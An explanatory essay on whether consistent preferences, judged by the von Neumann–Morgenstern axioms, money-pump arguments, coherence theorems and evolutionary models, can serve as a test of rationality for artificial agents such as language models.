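# Preference consistency as a test of rationality for artificial agents

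## What consistent preference means and why it is proposed as a test for artificial agents

Decision theorists and economists judge a chooser's preferences to be consistent when its rankings of options follow a short list of rules, or axioms. For instance, a chooser that ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water must also rank tea above water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* describes this kind of coherence as a minimal account of rationality, because it requires only that an agent's wants and beliefs be consistent with one another, not that the agent want particular things. Researchers now apply the same rules to artificial agents, especially language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text and increasingly carry out tasks for users.

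*Preferences and Utility*, in the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, defines an agent as rational if it obeys six axioms of preference. This definition can serve as a test of a trained system by checking whether its choices obey the axioms. The case for such a test draws on three claims that different authors make separately: selection favours consistent choosers, a system with limited computing power can be consistent, and an observer can check consistency from behaviour.

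### The four axioms

A preference relation ranks options in pairs. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it finds A at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A to B if it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and it is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. With an artificial agent, an observer infers the relation from what the agent chooses or says it would choose. The options may be plain outcomes or lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each.

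The best-known list of axioms goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944.

| Axiom | Requirement | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | An agent cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, and is not indifferent either. |
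| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. | An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. |
| Continuity | If an agent ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to it as B. | An agent would like $10 but refuses every gamble on $10 that carries any risk of death, however small. |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. | An agent prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, and reverses its choice when both chances shrink to a quarter of their size. |

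All four axioms are open to dispute. Some people object to continuity on the grounds that no chance of gaining $10 could be worth a risk to their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Completeness has more opponents. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgments an agent has but does not require it to have a judgment about everything. A common compromise allows gaps if the agent could fill them without violating the other axioms. In AI safety, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) opposes two of the axioms in its title. Incomplete preferences violate completeness, and non-Archimedean utilities, on which some goods outweigh any quantity of others, violate continuity.

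Completeness also raises a problem specific to tests of behaviour. The textbook's argument for the axiom is that an agent must act, and in acting it explicitly or implicitly prefers one outcome to another. But if preference is just choice, every agent that has to choose satisfies completeness automatically, so the axiom rules nothing out. An observer needs more than one choice to find a preferential gap, which is a pair of options that the agent neither ranks nor is indifferent between. The usual method is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent should then choose the improved option every time, while an agent with a gap may still choose either.

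### What the theorem establishes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the four axioms together are equivalent to the maximization of expected utility, the average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, and write L(ω) for the probability that lottery L gives to outcome ω. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when

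Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

with both sums running over all the outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit: if u works, so does au + b for any positive a.

To see how preferences determine utilities, suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Let u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. By continuity, there is some probability of Cardiff at which the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that probability is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would get 4, but the agent's preferences would be the same. For a more complicated lottery, independence allows each prize to be replaced with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds equally good. This reduces the whole lottery to a single probability of the best outcome, which is its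 expected utility on the 0-to-1 scale.

Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that an agent that satisfies the axioms behaves "as if" it were maximizing the expectation of a utility function. The words "as if" matter because the theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate utilities, store them or have any notion of them. Even a fixed table of answers would qualify if the answers satisfied the axioms.

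The theorem also does not predict that any actual agent will obey the axioms. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the mathematical result, which needs no substantive assumptions, from the claim, common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy such axioms. Supporting that claim requires arguments about what happens to agents that violate the axioms, and those arguments have premises that may be false.

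Consistency also doesn't determine what an agent prefers, so an agent with monstrous aims can satisfy every axiom. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an explanatory article from the AI safety community, uses pizza toppings as an example. Three toppings can be strictly ordered in six ways, and any of these orderings keeps an agent from paying for a series of trades that returns it to the topping it started with. No argument from consistency shows that pineapple is better than mushroom.

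### The Allais pair

Independence is the axiom with the most famous counterexamples, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) works through a version that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979. Most subjects chose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000. When they chose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, most took the chance of $4,000.

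No utility function fits both majority choices. With u(0) set to 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies that 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

These choices violate independence. Suppose someone draws one ticket from a box of four, where three are blank and the fourth entitles its holder to the option they picked in the first choice. If they picked the certain $3,000, they have a 25% chance of getting it. If they picked the gamble, they have a 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, chance of getting $4,000. The second choice is therefore the first with a three-quarters chance of nothing mixed into both options, and under independence this mixing should not change which option a person prefers.

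Expected utility theory allows an agent to take the $3,000 option both times because it dislikes risk, or the $4,000 option both times because the average winnings are higher ($3,200 against $3,000, then $800 against $750). It rules out only taking the $3,000 option in one choice and the $4,000 option in the other.

Many people who see the contradiction still find the switch reasonable. In the first choice, someone who gambles and loses gets nothing after giving up a sure $3,000, while in the second choice nothing was ever sure. Koch and colleagues formalize this reasoning in a model where utility depends on both what the agent gets and what the other option would have paid. An agent who feels enough regret can make both majority choices and still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the axioms now apply to outcomes that include the forgone payoff. Whether the Allais choices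 are inconsistent therefore depends partly on how the observer describes the outcomes.

Independence in this sense is a condition on lotteries. The similarly named independence of irrelevant alternatives is a condition on menus, and it requires that adding an option to a menu does not change the ranking of the options already there. A diner who chooses fish over steak, but chooses steak when chicken is added to the menu, violates the condition on menus even though the choice involves no lotteries. The Allais chooser violates the condition on lotteries while facing only two options at a time.

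The condition on menus also bears on transitivity. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, reports an argument by the economist Paul Anand against those who call a preference cycle a logical error. Anand argues that a cycle is an error only if one assumes that preferences between two things cannot change when other things are added to or removed from the menu, and that this assumption needs its own defence.

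### Three meanings of rationality

Calling a consistent chooser "rational" adopts one of several meanings of the word that have long been confused. In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three, which Veit summarizes. Philosophers and psychologists mostly mean good reasoning, which requires an agent to form its beliefs by an appropriate process and for appropriate reasons. Economists mean consistent choice, whatever process produces it. Biologists mean behaviour that maximizes fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving descendants.

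The proposed test for artificial agents adopts the economists' meaning. A language model that chooses in a cycle fails, however good its written reasoning, and consistent choices are enough to pass. This meaning alone gives no reason to expect anything to be consistent, so defenders of the test borrow the idea of selection from biology. Levine argues that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle and end up poorer than it began (the trap known as a money pump). Over time, competition may therefore select for agents that observers can model as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them that way. Whatever decides which systems survive, such as profits in a market, plays the role of fitness.

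This attempt to ground consistency in fitness has to explain how the two are connected. In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) interpret work by Kacelnik and two co-authors as showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour in animals. They are not sufficient because an animal that consistently prefers starving to eating can satisfy transitivity but will die. It is harder to determine whether selection eliminates inconsistent agents, and the answer may differ between a foraging bird and a trading program.

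Veit argues that there is no "one true theory of rationality" by which to judge transitivity right or wrong, and that researchers should adopt or drop the axiom depending on what a given model is for. A defender of the test can accept this but must then state the test's purpose. For artificial agents, that purpose is mostly to find out whether a system has goals of its own that an observer could identify.

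### Why learned agents need a behavioural criterion

The programmers of a classic chess engine write a function that scores positions, so anyone who wants to know what the engine maximizes can read the code. A learned agent's choices come from training, not from a utility function written by its designers. Developers first train a language model, for example, to predict the next fragment of text, then to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, and often to solve mathematical and coding problems.

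Levine cautions against identifying the missing utility function with the reward, the numerical score that reinforcement learning uses to reinforce some actions over others. A trained agent's effective utility often differs from the reward, especially in surroundings unlike those of its training. Inspecting the system's internals does not yet settle what the function is either, because even the engineers who design current systems often cannot follow their workings except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. Behaviour is therefore the most accessible evidence.

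*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why results like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem suit such evidence. These results show that behaviour satisfies their axioms if and only if some objective accounts for it. A tester can therefore give a model invented choice problems and check its answers against each other, without an answer key and without deciding beforehand which objective the model should have.

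Even a perfect score on a consistency test would not fully reveal an agent's goals and beliefs. When a lottery's probabilities are given, a consistent agent's choices determine its utility function except for the zero point and unit of measurement. But when the agent has to rely on its own beliefs, Levine notes, the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of goals and beliefs. For example, a delivery drone that flies to the wrong address may have that address as its goal, or it may have a bad map.

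### Four demands on a working criterion

The axioms can serve as a criterion only if an observer can check them from behaviour, some behaviour would violate them, a real system can satisfy them, and the observer can learn something about a system from its violations.

The axioms are hard to check directly because the theorem concerns preferences over an infinite set of lotteries, while a tester only ever has a finite record of choices. Andrews points out that no finite set of answers could contradict some of the axioms, such as continuity. He proposes using conditions made for finite data instead, such as the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) for purchases under a budget. A model that satisfies such a condition will pass any other test of the same standard on the same data. Andrews also recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, because a language model can play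 many characters, and it is not clear that its answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role.

Theorists most easily forget the requirement that some behaviour should fail the test. An agent that is forced to choose satisfies completeness automatically, and the other axioms can become just as trivial if outcomes are described in enough detail. If outcomes are whole histories, for example, an agent that pays to move from A to B to C and back to A would normally look irrational but may have a utility function that favours going in circles. A tester therefore has to decide what counts as the same outcome before looking at the choices. With everyday descriptions of outcomes, the axioms do rule out some behaviour. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models a battery of questions on all four axioms and found that models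 often failed when they answered without first reasoning in text. Compliance was consistently higher in models that reasoned first.

Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture, in which an agent updates its beliefs exactly and picks the best of an exponentially large number of possible futures. Consistency does not always require much computation. A program that ranks every lottery by its average payout in dollars satisfies all four axioms with a little arithmetic. Consistency is harder to achieve when the agent's goals are complex and the consequences of its choices are hard to work out. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a more relaxed standard. Following the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, it suggests that an agent's decisions may need to be judged relative to the information,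 time and resources it had when it made them. This is sensible, but some behaviour should still fail the test. Someone therefore has to set the limits in advance, because a defender who can always plead a lack of time can excuse any inconsistency.

The least settled of the four matters is what a failure reveals, as the Allais pair illustrates. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a chooser who makes random slips will slip more often in the second choice. Some people who prefer the $3,000 option in both cases will then appear to switch. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 participants to put values on such lotteries instead of choosing between them and found no evidence of a systematic preference of the Allais kind. Echenique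 and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation method is biased and defend a stricter test based on choices. Since economists still disagree about whether the best-known inconsistency in human choice reflects preference or noise, a single reversal by a language model is weak evidence about its preferences.

A stable violation may also reflect a preference worth having. Andrews (2026), in the February version of *Revealed Rationality*, calls the choice of axioms a substantive decision and gives the example of ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones. Subjective expected utility, which extends the theory to agents that supply their own probabilities, rules out this tendency, though some might want that caution in a system facing real uncertainty. Tak and colleagues observed it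 in Qwen3, a reasoning model. The model strongly favoured a bet with a known 50% chance of winning over one whose odds it could not know, even though reasoning models had scored best on the four axioms.

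## Arguments that inconsistent agents can be exploited

The usual argument against inconsistent preferences is that they leave the agent worse off by its own standards. On this argument, an agent that violates an axiom will accept a money pump, a series of trades that leads to a sure loss. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that violating an axiom is irrational, and writers on AI safety use them to predict that capable artificial systems will come to satisfy the axioms. Unlike the claim about irrationality, the prediction also depends on how people build the systems and what the systems will encounter.

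### A pump for cyclic preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of an academic choosing between three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when two salaries are close and the higher salary when they are far apart, and therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each change of contract.

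| Trade | Why the academic accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more in salary | $20 |
| C for B | A better title for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | A better title for $500 less | $60 |

The academic now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. Ten rounds would cost $600.

The loss depends on several assumptions. The academic must consider each trade in isolation, without foreseeing where the series leads. They must still prefer each trade with the fee included, and their preferences must not change along the way. Someone must also offer the trades, and an agent with the same cyclic preferences may lose nothing if it never meets such a dean. Gustafsson considers this last point irrelevant, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on its luck. But the likelihood of such offers is harder to ignore when making forecasts about AI systems.

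### Agents that foresee the trades

An agent that knows the whole series of trades can avoid the simple pump by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last trade to the first. Suppose that only the last trade carries a fee, and write A⁻ for A with the fee paid. The agent would accept the last trade, because it prefers A⁻ to B. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A⁻, and since it prefers C to A⁻, it would refuse that swap. So it trades A for C, which it prefers to A, and stops there without paying the fee.

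In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) described a money pump that works even against an agent with foresight, in which a persistent exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses. But the argument assumes that the agent expects to choose rationally in the future, even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this difficulty by asking for the fee at the start. The agent holds A, and the exploiter first offers to leave for a small payment. If the agent refuses, it may swap A for B, and if it refuses again, it may swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. At the last offer, the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. Foreseeing this, it would take B at the second offer, because it prefers B to C. It therefore pays the fee at the first offer, because it prefers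 A minus the fee (A⁻) to B. The agent has paid to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so the argument doesn't require the agent to expect that it would choose rationally after a mistake.

The same reasoning can lead the agent to pay $1,000,000.02 at the first offer. This happens if each preference in the cycle still holds when the preferred option costs one cent more, and an exploiter plans about a hundred million offers, each one cent cheaper than the one before.

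These pumps still assume what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. An agent that resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and did so, would keep A without paying. Gustafsson replies that at the last offer this agent would prefer C to A, so refusing would mean choosing against its own preference. He adds that if it instead revised its preferences to favor refusing, it would concede that the original ones were at fault. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical blog post about the book, rejects separability because in some decision problems agents do better if they take account of branches they can no longer reach. Whether or not rationality requires separability, it is a doubtful premise for forecasting how artificial agents will behave, because a program that keeps to a plan is easy to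 write.

### A pump for incomplete preferences

An agent with a preferential gap faces a different money pump. Suppose it owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and cannot rank the two together against its long-lost wedding album. It prefers the egg and the dollar to the egg alone, but it cannot rank the egg alone against the album either. An exploiter offers the album for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg for the album. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it has its egg back and has lost a dollar. An agent that was indifferent between the album and the egg with the dollar would refuse the second trade, because it would prefer the album to the egg alone.

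Treating every gap in an agent's incomplete preferences as a tie can contradict the preferences it does have. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If both gaps were ties, all three toppings would have the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

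The pump for gaps allows the agent to lose but doesn't force it to. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it turned down earlier. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This way, it avoids a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.

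Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming, and can use backward induction. Suppose the agent holds the album, and the policy bars a new option because the agent earlier turned down X, which it prefers to that option. If the agent preferred the new option to the album, then by transitivity it would also prefer X to the album, and the policy would have kept it from holding the album. The same reasoning applies to unforeseen offers, as long as the agent can always keep what it has.

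One commenter on the essay pointed out a drawback of the policy: the agent must remember what it has turned down. An agent could avoid needing memory by trading only for something strictly better than what it holds, but it would then miss some gains. If it owns the egg and can get the egg plus a dollar only by first trading for the album, it will refuse that first trade because the album isn't strictly better than the egg.

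Gustafsson has a stronger pump that does force a loss on a cautious agent. Suppose the agent owns the egg and some cash, and no difference of a dollar or two settles its choice between egg and album. The exploiter makes four offers in order, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

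At the last offer, the agent might accept because it cannot rank the options. If it refuses the free swap, it therefore risks paying $1 for the album and cannot get anything it prefers to a free album, so it would take the free swap. When the exploiter asks for $2, the agent must therefore choose between the egg at a cost of $2 and a free album, and it might pay. If it refuses to pay $1, it risks paying $2 and cannot get anything it prefers to the egg at a cost of $1, so the cautious agent pays the $1.

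Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for the egg will not pay $2 for it, and one that has refused a free swap will not pay for the same swap. The agent can refuse every offer without being exploited. Gustafsson would object that earlier refusals are in the past and give the agent no reason to decline the last offer. Even if he is right about rationality, his objection does not show whether capable systems will use the policy, and an agent with gaps in its preferences has a good reason to use it.

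*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a technical article from an AI safety research programme, extends the defence. Its rule has the agent compare whole plans, discard those that are strictly worse than another available plan, and follow any that remain. The article proves that an agent with this rule neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even when some outcomes depend on chance. These results weaken the case for completeness considerably. (Whether developers should want AI systems to have gaps is a separate question.)

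### Whether a theorem rules out other agents

Thornley's broader aim is to rebut an argument that AI safety writers had repeated for about fifteen years. They claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They concluded that sufficiently advanced systems, which would not pursue dominated strategies, would look like expected utility maximizers. Thornley replies that no such theorem exists.

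He reviews the results that people usually cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey connect axioms to expected utility and do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments concern preferences, but they rely on premises such as separability, which a theorem would not need.

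The complete class theorem comes closest. It says that a policy, or rule for acting on observations, is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a positive chance. Suppose there are two circumstances, and three policies have utilities of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) in them. Tossing a coin between the first two policies gives an average of 1.5 in each circumstance, so it dominates the third. No probabilities make the third policy the best choice, because one of the first two always has an expected utility of at least 1.5.

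But writing down those numbers requires a single scale for all results, which an agent with preferential gaps lacks. Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. The theorem therefore cannot show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

Some critics objected to the essay's title. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem can fail. Thornley answered that people may use the term "coherence theorem" more broadly, but that the premise the AI argument needs is still false.

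A more substantial objection is that money pumps can justify the assumptions of the complete class theorem. If agents with cyclic preferences and agents with preference gaps can both be exploited, the theorem can complete the argument. But the pump for cycles rules out only cycles, which does not establish full transitivity, and Thornley's policy blocks the pump for gaps.

The most important objection for a test of behaviour is that decision theory concerns what an agent does, not what happens inside it. An agent that keeps to its past choices may look from outside as if it had a complete ranking, and the complete class theorem would then apply to it. Thornley replies that behaviour alone does not show whether an agent is losing anything. An agent that pays to trade around a cycle of ice cream flavours is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades.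 Once observers have settled what the agent's preferences are about, they can detect gaps in those preferences from outside.

An observer who watched a single series of trades would see the agent refuse the egg and might conclude that it prefers the album. But the agent might take the egg if it had not just given up the dollar. A tester therefore has to vary the history of offers before inferring an agent's preference ranking from its choices.

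Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, though he does not argue the point in full. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives reasons to doubt this. Once a mule that cannot rank hay against water sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it chose its direction arbitrarily, so its walk does not show that it ranks hay above water. The article also proves that some sets of options stay unranked however many choices an agent makes, if the agent does not know the structure of the choices ahead.

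Critics also asked for an example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Commenters suggested a system that doesn't rank every possible trade because doing so would take too many resources, one that imitates human values, including their gaps, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations. These are sketches, so they show at most that such a system is conceivable.

### Histories, resources and the triviality objection

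The dispute over what preferences are about leads to a more general objection by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which Grace (2021) restates in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. If outcomes can be whole histories, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to its doing exactly what it does in each possible history and 0 to anything else. Saying that a system maximizes expected utility therefore excludes no behaviour and gives no reason to expect the system to pursue recognizable goals or to be dangerous.

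The natural reply is to fix in advance which resources count. If only dollars and the goods the agent holds count, an agent that pays for each trade in a cycle has lost money by the end. Gustafsson's principle is that two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Applying it requires a prior view of what an agent may reasonably care about, and critics dispute his view. *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who repeatedly pays to move between two cities and suggests that this person may value the route rather than the location.

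The developer of an artificial agent can often stipulate which resources count. For example, a company that deploys a purchasing agent can decide that the agent's budget counts and the order in which it browses a catalogue does not. The exploitation argument then makes a substantive claim, but only about waste of the chosen resource. A program that refuses every trade never wastes money, but we can learn almost nothing about its goals from that.

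### Grace's case for a pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent for some agent but thinks Shah's objection addresses the wrong question. Coherence arguments matter if they make some kinds of behaviour more likely, even if they rule none out, and Grace argues that they do so through an agent's internal states.

Suppose an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening-only access. Some utility function fits these choices, so an outside observer could excuse them. But if the program prefers that its user have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weights these aims differently in each comparison, it is giving money away by its own standards and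 has a reason to change.

An agent's preferences could change because the agent revises them, because its designers or the process that selects it change them, or because it competes with more coherent agents. Grace expects revised preferences to stay close to the original ones. For example, a program that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. The program will also stop working against itself, so Grace expects revision on the whole to make agents more recognizably goal-directed.

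These arguments do not guarantee that agents will become coherent. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans still make the inconsistent Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. The arguments may not apply to a system that has behavioral tendencies but nothing like preferences. This seriously limits their use for learned agents, because one cannot tell from their choices alone whether conflicting preferences produced them.

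### How much support each axiom receives

The prohibition on cyclic preferences has the best support. Gustafsson's money pump with an upfront fee works against cycles of any length and does not assume that preferences are complete. He extends the argument to cycles that contain some indifference. For example, a coffee drinker who cannot taste a one-lump difference may be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but still prefer three to one. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency, not completeness or full transitivity. Suzumura consistency forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that where no outcome depends on chance, an agent that meets this condition can avoid every forced money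 pump, even if it looks no further than the next trade.

Full transitivity has weaker support, because it also excludes an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If this agent does not foresee the trades it will be offered, it may choose C over A, pay a cent to swap C for B, and pay another cent to swap B for A. It is then two cents worse off than if it had chosen A at the start, as it would have done had it foreseen the trades. Thornley's policy would also prevent the loss, but only by making the agent refuse to swap C for B even though it prefers B. An agent that loses money because it lacks foresight may not be irrational, but real systems often lack foresight, so the loss still matters for forecasts.

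Exploitation arguments give independence moderate support. The Allais chooser prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose they hold a ticket with a 25% chance of yielding the 80% gamble, which gives them a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. If the ticket wins, an exploiter will offer to swap the gamble for a certain $3,000, unless the chooser pays a small fee now. The chooser knows they would accept the swap, which would turn the ticket into a 25% chance of $3,000. They prefer the 20% chance of $4,000, so they pay the fee, although they could keep that chance for free by declining the swap.

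This pump assumes separability but not completeness. It rules out only outright reversals, but the independence axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is stronger because it also forbids an agent that prefers one lottery to another from becoming indifferent when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Gustafsson's argument for the stronger version assumes completeness and transitivity.

No true money pump supports the continuity axiom. An agent that will not accept any risk of a terrible outcome may pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, a penny to remove a 0.1% risk, and so on, however small the risk. Each payment buys a real reduction in risk, and the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, though the payments may look excessive. Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity almost a money-pump argument. Bales concludes that the simple case for expecting advanced AI to maximize expected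 utility fails at this axiom, and he doubts that such systems must avoid making these payments.

Of the four axioms behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, completeness has the least support as a prediction, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by following a policy that respects all the preferences it has. The theorem needs all four axioms, so exploitation arguments do not establish that capable agents will maximize expected utility. They do give good reason to expect few preference cycles that cause losses in a system that trades often, faces opponents who look for weaknesses, and can correct its own losses.

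## Evolutionary models and the choices of animals

A money pump threatens only agents that meet someone willing to exploit them, but natural selection could act against inconsistency far more widely. Almost everything an animal does affects how many offspring it leaves, so animals whose choices work against one another should leave fewer descendants, and consistent choosers should take over. Economists and biologists have worked out when this argument holds, and have also found conditions under which selection favours animals that violate the axioms. Experimenters have observed violations in several species.

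### Why selection might favour consistent choosers

William Cooper (2009), in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, presents a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies satisfy the postulates of Leonard Savage's expected utility theory, in which agents supply their own probabilities. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rival strategy can spread in a population that already follows it. Cooper's argument begins in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Decision Logic* (2009) with life-history strategies, which govern how an organism divides its resources between survival and reproduction over its life. Miller (2009), in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, calls Cooper's thesis bold because it covers the standards of reasoning as well as the ability to reason. On this view, any other standards would be a disadvantage in the long run.

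The proof in Cooper's *Appendix* (2009) is limited because it assumes the conditions of one particular model. Cooper's *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* proposes that evolutionary theory should supply a more widely applicable theory of rationality than the classical one.

The link between selection and expected utility is clearest in a large population where each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) analyzes this case for asexual organisms. Individual luck averages out, so each type grows at a rate equal to its expected number of offspring, and the type with the highest expected number takes over. If a function f gives the number of offspring produced from a given amount of resources, then the value of a gamble over resources is the average of f over its outcomes,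 weighted by their probabilities. This is an expected utility, with f as the utility function.

Suppose one unit of food supports one offspring, five units support four, and nine units support five. An animal can choose between five units for certain and an even chance of one unit or nine. Both options average five units of food, but the safe one yields four offspring and the gamble yields an average of three. Selection favours animals that take the safe option. These animals look averse to risk, and they satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms because they rank every gamble by its expected number of offspring.

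### Why evolution would produce utility functions at all

Selection could in principle produce animals with a fixed response to every situation and no preferences in any useful sense. Robson and Robalino explain why it might not by comparing evolution to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager. The owner sets the manager's incentives but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows more about the business. Similarly, selection over many generations can build in a taste for a balanced diet, whose benefits a single animal would hardly notice, but not knowledge of where this week's berries are. An animal that values foods by their effect on fitness and learns where to find them benefits from both its ancestors' experience and its own.

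The economist Arthur Robson put this argument in a stronger form in an earlier paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). He considers individuals that choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. A utility function based on the expected production of offspring, together with a simple rule of thumb, lets them adapt quickly whatever the payoffs turn out to be, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for every distribution of payoffs must contain this utility function implicitly, in the sense that an observer could recover it from the choices. A rule that works well in only one environment need not contain any such function.

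An animal that cared only about offspring would have too few of them to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An animal with no inborn preference tries each option once, commits to the one that did better, and guesses if they tie. It settles on A only two-thirds of the time, so after the trial it can expect about 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for an animal born preferring A.

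Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, add the example of choosing a mate. People are not born knowing that the compatibility of two parents' immune systems affects their children's health, but people with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to each other. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that an animal cannot use its fitness to guide its choices because the results take longer than its lifetime to appear. Selection therefore produces animals that pursue food, warmth and sex for their own sake. If their preferences are consistent, that consistency applies to these goods rather than to fitness itself.

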